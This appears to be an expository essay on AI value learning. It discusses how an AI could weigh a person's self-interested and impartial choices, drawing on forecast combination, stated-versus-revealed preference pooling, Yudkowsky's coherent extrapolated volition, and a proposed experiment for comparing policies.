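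Each choice therefore gets more weight the less accurate the other one is. Suppose the remaining stake bias has a standard deviation of 2 euros and the noise 1 euro, so A1 = 4 + 1 = 5. For the disinterested choice, suppose they are 1 euro and 1.5 euros, so A2 = 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. The weight on the disinterested choice is then 5/8.25, or about 0.61, and the AI's estimate of m is 51.6 euros. An AI that relied on the disinterested choice alone would have an expected squared error of 3.25 instead of 1.97.

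The formula comes from forecasting. *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces it to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on combining pairs of forecasts, and notes that with the right weights the combination is at least as accurate as the best single forecast. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) says their first step was to check each set of forecasts for bias and correct it.

Forecasters can do this because they eventually learn what happened, but nobody ever observes m. To get the 16 euros, an AI would probably compare other people's self-interested choices with their disinterested ones, which assumes that the disinterested ones are right on average. If spectators all give 5 euros too little to one side, the correction will be 5 euros too large, and both estimates of m will be 5 euros too low, so their agreement won't be evidence that either is right.

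### How the weight changes

| Situation | A1 | A2 | Weight on the disinterested choice | Expected squared error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5 | 3.25 | 0.61 | 1.97 |
| Large elicitation bias | 5 | 18.25 | 0.22 | 3.92 |
| Errors that tend to go together | 5 | 3.25 | 0.71 | 2.88 |
| Two different values, estimating what is fair | 405 | 3.25 | 0.99 | 3.22 |
| Two different values, estimating what she wants to do with her own money | 5 | 403.25 | 0.01 | 4.94 |

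The second row raises the standard deviation of the elicitation bias from 1 euro to 4. This is plausible, since a tick box moved the average division by 17 percent of the money. Asking her again on the same form would hardly help. Nine answers would cut the variance of the noise from 2.25 to 0.25 but leave the bias unchanged, so the weight would rise only from 0.22 to 0.24. In the original example, where noise was the larger problem, nine answers would raise the weight from 0.61 to 0.80.

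The two errors are correlated when a stake also affects the disinterested choice, as it seems to have done among Konow's better-paid students. If C is the covariance of the errors, the best weight becomes (A1 − C)/(A1 + A2 − 2C). With C = 2 it rises to 0.71 because the self-interested choice adds less information, though the disinterested choice is no more accurate than before. If C is larger than A2, the weight exceeds 1. At C = 3.5 it is 1.2, and the AI would put m at 49.2, below both estimates. That would be reasonable if the AI knew C exactly, but a small mistake about C would change the answer a lot. *Forecast combinations* reports that methods which ignore correlations have done better in practice than methods which try to estimate them. A designer would do better to prevent the correlation, for example by asking about strangers before the woman has any money of her own to divide.

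The last two rows drop the assumption that both choices estimate the same thing. If keeping 70 euros is her considered choice rather than a lapse, there is no stake bias to subtract on average. Her 70 is then a good estimate of what she wants to do with her own money, but it is 20 euros above what she thinks is fair, which adds 20², or 400, to its expected squared error as an estimate of fairness. Her 50 is 20 euros too low as an estimate of what she wants to keep. The AI should therefore give more weight to the 70 if it is trying to learn what she wants to do with her own money, and more to the 50 if it is trying to learn what she thinks is fair.

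### Letting disinterested choices override

An AI could skip these calculations and always follow the disinterested choice. The case for this is strongest when the stake is large and the question is plainly about fairness. If a well-paid person tells an AI what tax rates are just, and the stake bias has a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 2, the formula gives the disinterested choice a weight of 0.99. Always following that choice is then nearly optimal, and it doesn't require estimating a variance.

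Applied to everything, the same rule gives away 20 euros that the woman wanted to keep. It also gives her choices the most weight when she has the least reason to look for a cheaper way of doing the right thing. *Self-Integrity and the Drowning Child*, a piece of fiction, illustrates this problem with a teacher who asks a class whether it would be right to ruin very expensive clothes to save a child from a pond. Everyone says yes except one boy, who would take fifteen seconds to undress first. The teacher defends him, pointing out that it's easy to recommend a sacrifice you don't have to make. None of the others had thought of undressing, or of sending the bill to the parents' insurer. A story can't establish how people behave, but an AI that learned from that class would learn to ruin clothes unnecessarily.

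Some people in AI alignment research also worry that a group's answers can be circular. This happens if everyone claims to want only the common good, and an AI defines the common good as the average of what everyone claims to want. Suppose ten colleagues have 5,000 euros to spend and each would most like 500 euros in cash. An AI asks them what would be best for the team. Each guesses that the others would enjoy a weekend away, so each suggests one. The AI finds unanimous support for a trip that nobody wants. It could have prevented this by asking what each of them would like for themselves.

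The worry applies less to choices that don't require guessing what other people want. Spectators who divide money between strangers choose a specific amount, and most can connect it to something definite, such as who did the work. Also, if people exaggerate their unselfishness on one subject, that doesn't mean they are insincere about everything else.

### Pooling the evidence

Transport researchers have long pooled real and imaginary choices. According to *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), this is common practice in choice modelling, because real choices tie the imaginary ones to what people do. A recent example is *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026), which studied how 100 people travelled. In its joint models, the same tastes are assumed to lie behind actual trips and survey answers, but the answers can be noisier. Survey questions help here because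 they can include options, such as shared electric bikes, that the record of actual trips did not cover.

Those models use a single number to scale down every taste in the survey data. That can correct for noise, but not for a survey in which people understate how much they mind paying and are accurate about how much they mind walking. An AI that pooled the woman's choices this way would likewise be unable to correct for a questionnaire that made her more egalitarian but no less consistent.

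*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) handles six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, by treating each as a choice from a set of options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that a system learned better when researchers estimated how reliable each kind of feedback was instead of assuming a default value, and that overestimating people's rationality could seriously harm learning. When people's actions served their goals very poorly, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations. So neither what people do nor what they say is always the better evidence of their values.

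Pooling works best when both kinds of choice concern the same question and someone has measured their errors. A poor correction for those errors can be worse than none. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* describes a study of Sydney motorists that found this for survey answers. If the two choices concern different questions, pooling produces a compromise that answers neither. With a weight of 0.61 on the 50 euros the woman thinks fair and 0.39 on the 70 she wants, the AI would keep about 58 euros for her.

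### Using each choice for its own question

The last two rows of the table suggest that the AI could use the woman's personal choices to run her own life and her disinterested ones to set rules between other people. It would keep 70 euros when it spends her money and recommend an even split when it advises her on a dispute between two employees.

The separation need not be complete, because a choice can be informative about a person without being an estimate of what she will do. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two job-seekers. One reports a 90 percent chance of accepting a job in every scenario, while the other reports 90 percent only if the pay is high. Both may exaggerate, but their answers still show that they are different kinds of people. In the paper's retirement study, Americans' stated plans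 implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points, while their actual choices implied a smaller effect. The researchers used the stated plans only to sort people, and their combined estimates were close to those from actual choices. Similarly, an AI could treat the woman's even split as a sign that she cares about equality, and use it to predict which charities she would like, without concluding that she wants to keep only 50 euros.

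Few decisions are purely personal or purely about rules between people. If the woman divides a bonus pool that includes her own bonus, she is setting both a rule between people and her own income. Someone has to classify the case, and if she does it herself, she has a stake in the classification, because she could call a decision personal whenever a fair rule would leave her worse off.

Even a clear line between disinterested and personal choices might leave most of the world's resources on the personal side. Some effective altruists, who try to find the ways of doing the most good, argue that well-aligned AI would mainly serve people's own consumption. They point out that a typical American household devoted only 3.1 percent of its spending to gifts and charity in 2019. They also argue that customers will pay for an AI that works for them, much as employers hire people to work for the firm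 and not for humanity. Most people also eat meat even though they dislike animal suffering. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* concludes that work on alignment clearly benefits people alive today, but that its effect on total well-being is very uncertain.

One reply is that selfish wants can be fully satisfied. Two people might each spend 50,000 euros a year and give away 3.1 percent of it, but one will always give 3.1 percent, while the other has no use for more than 500,000 euros a year and would give away the rest. If AI made both a hundred times richer, the first would give 155,000 euros and the second 4.5 million, even though their current budgets are identical. The sceptics answer that people today are far richer than their ancestors without being obviously more generous. Others expect people to buy things that restrain them, such as an AI that makes them keep to an exercise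 plan, or to support limits on their own selfishness for their grandchildren's sake.

Asking people what they would do with such wealth would be the obvious way to settle this, but the answers are hard to interpret. Suppose the woman says she would give most of it to food banks. Alignment researchers distinguish three things that a statement about a distant situation can involve:

1. What she would actually want if she became that rich, which might be a larger house.
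2. What she now thinks she should do in that situation.
3. A mistaken picture of the situation, for instance if nobody in such a rich world needed food banks.

An AI can safely discount the mistake. She doesn't now have the preference she would actually have if she became rich, and she may never have it. That preference could also depend on whether she became rich through work, luck or inheritance, so an AI that influenced how she got there would be choosing the preferences it later served. She does hold her present judgment, but if the AI enforces it, she may one day resent being bound by a judgment she made before she knew what wealth was like. Where these readings conflict badly, an AI could try to avoid bringing the situation about until people have thought about it further.

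### Asking people which choices should count

The remaining policy is to ask the woman which of her choices the AI should learn from. Its great advantage is that she makes the normative assumption herself.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an idealised version of this for a superintelligent AI. It would do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that their wishes agreed. Before working out what a person, Fred, wants, it would ask, "Does Fred want this desire included in his volition?" Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but claims to be protecting others, and would be horrified by the decision if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

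This gives neither of the woman's choices automatic priority. Her wish for the extra 20 euros would count if she still stood by it after learning and thinking more. Yudkowsky gives ideals some advantage, because he wants to include what people wish they were as well as what they are. But he also wants the AI to be more cautious when someone's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, contradictory or hard to explain to the person as they are now. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, adds that the AI should leave a matter alone when people's wishes about it disagree. For example, the AI might protect everyone from extinction but take no position on pizza toppings.

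Yudkowsky removes people's stakes at a different point, when they advise him on how to design the AI. If someone says that the AI should simply obey them, Yudkowsky replies that he will delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it, so the adviser has to recommend a general policy. The people whose wishes the AI then extrapolates can be as selfish as they like. He worried that most might remain selfish and might vote for rules that allow cruelty to beings with no vote, but he thought that rigging the result in advance would amount to taking over the world. Arbital describes a fallback for when the extrapolated wishes of the AI's builders reject the outcome. The AI repeats the process without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. This discounts some self-interest, but only the kind that involves no concern for others.

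Nobody knows how to carry out such an extrapolation. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* objects that the extrapolation is loosely defined and may not produce a single answer. The essay proposes using evolutionary theory instead to explain what people value and when they make mistakes. This proposal has the same problem as Hanson's evolutionary argument, because the woman's wish for money presumably evolved just as her sense of fairness did.

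An ordinary assistant can only ask, and the answer depends on the wording. "Should I act on your principles or your impulses?" invites one reply, and "Should I let you decide what to do with your own money?" invites the other. An AI can therefore steer the answer, even unintentionally. The woman may also give whichever answer sounds better, which is Hanson's complaint about ideals in general. Yudkowsky advises human helpers not to go beyond what a friend would readily agree to after hearing it explained, which is a sensible limit here.

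### Testing a policy

Researchers could compare the four policies by checking which leads to decisions that people later endorse. They would recruit several hundred people, have each make real choices, some about their own money and some about strangers', and ask which of those choices an AI should learn from. Four versions of an AI, one for each policy, would then propose decisions in new cases.

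A month later, the participants would learn more about the people affected, see their own earlier choices side by side, and find out how wording tends to shift such answers. They would then accept or reject each proposal without knowing which policy had produced it. If people mostly want an AI to keep the two questions apart, they should accept 70 euros when the money is their own and 50 when it belongs to strangers. If they regard their self-interest as a lapse, they should prefer 50 both times. A second group would judge the proposals without the extra information, to show whether it made a difference. Some cases should appear twice to measure how consistently people judge them, since that limits how reliably any policy can predict their verdicts.

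This test again makes a normative assumption, that informed approval is a better guide to values than the choices that came before it. It also favours the policy of asking people, since that policy uses the same kind of judgment as the test. Researchers can at least find out how much the results depend on the assumption. They could make accepting a proposal binding for half of the participants, so that 20 euros of their own money would go to a stranger. If these participants defend the 70–30 split and the others condemn it, a month of reflection has not resolved the original conflict. Researchers could also vary which argument participants hear last, the one for equal shares or the one for keeping one's own money. If approval follows the most recent argument, it is too unstable to decide between the policies.
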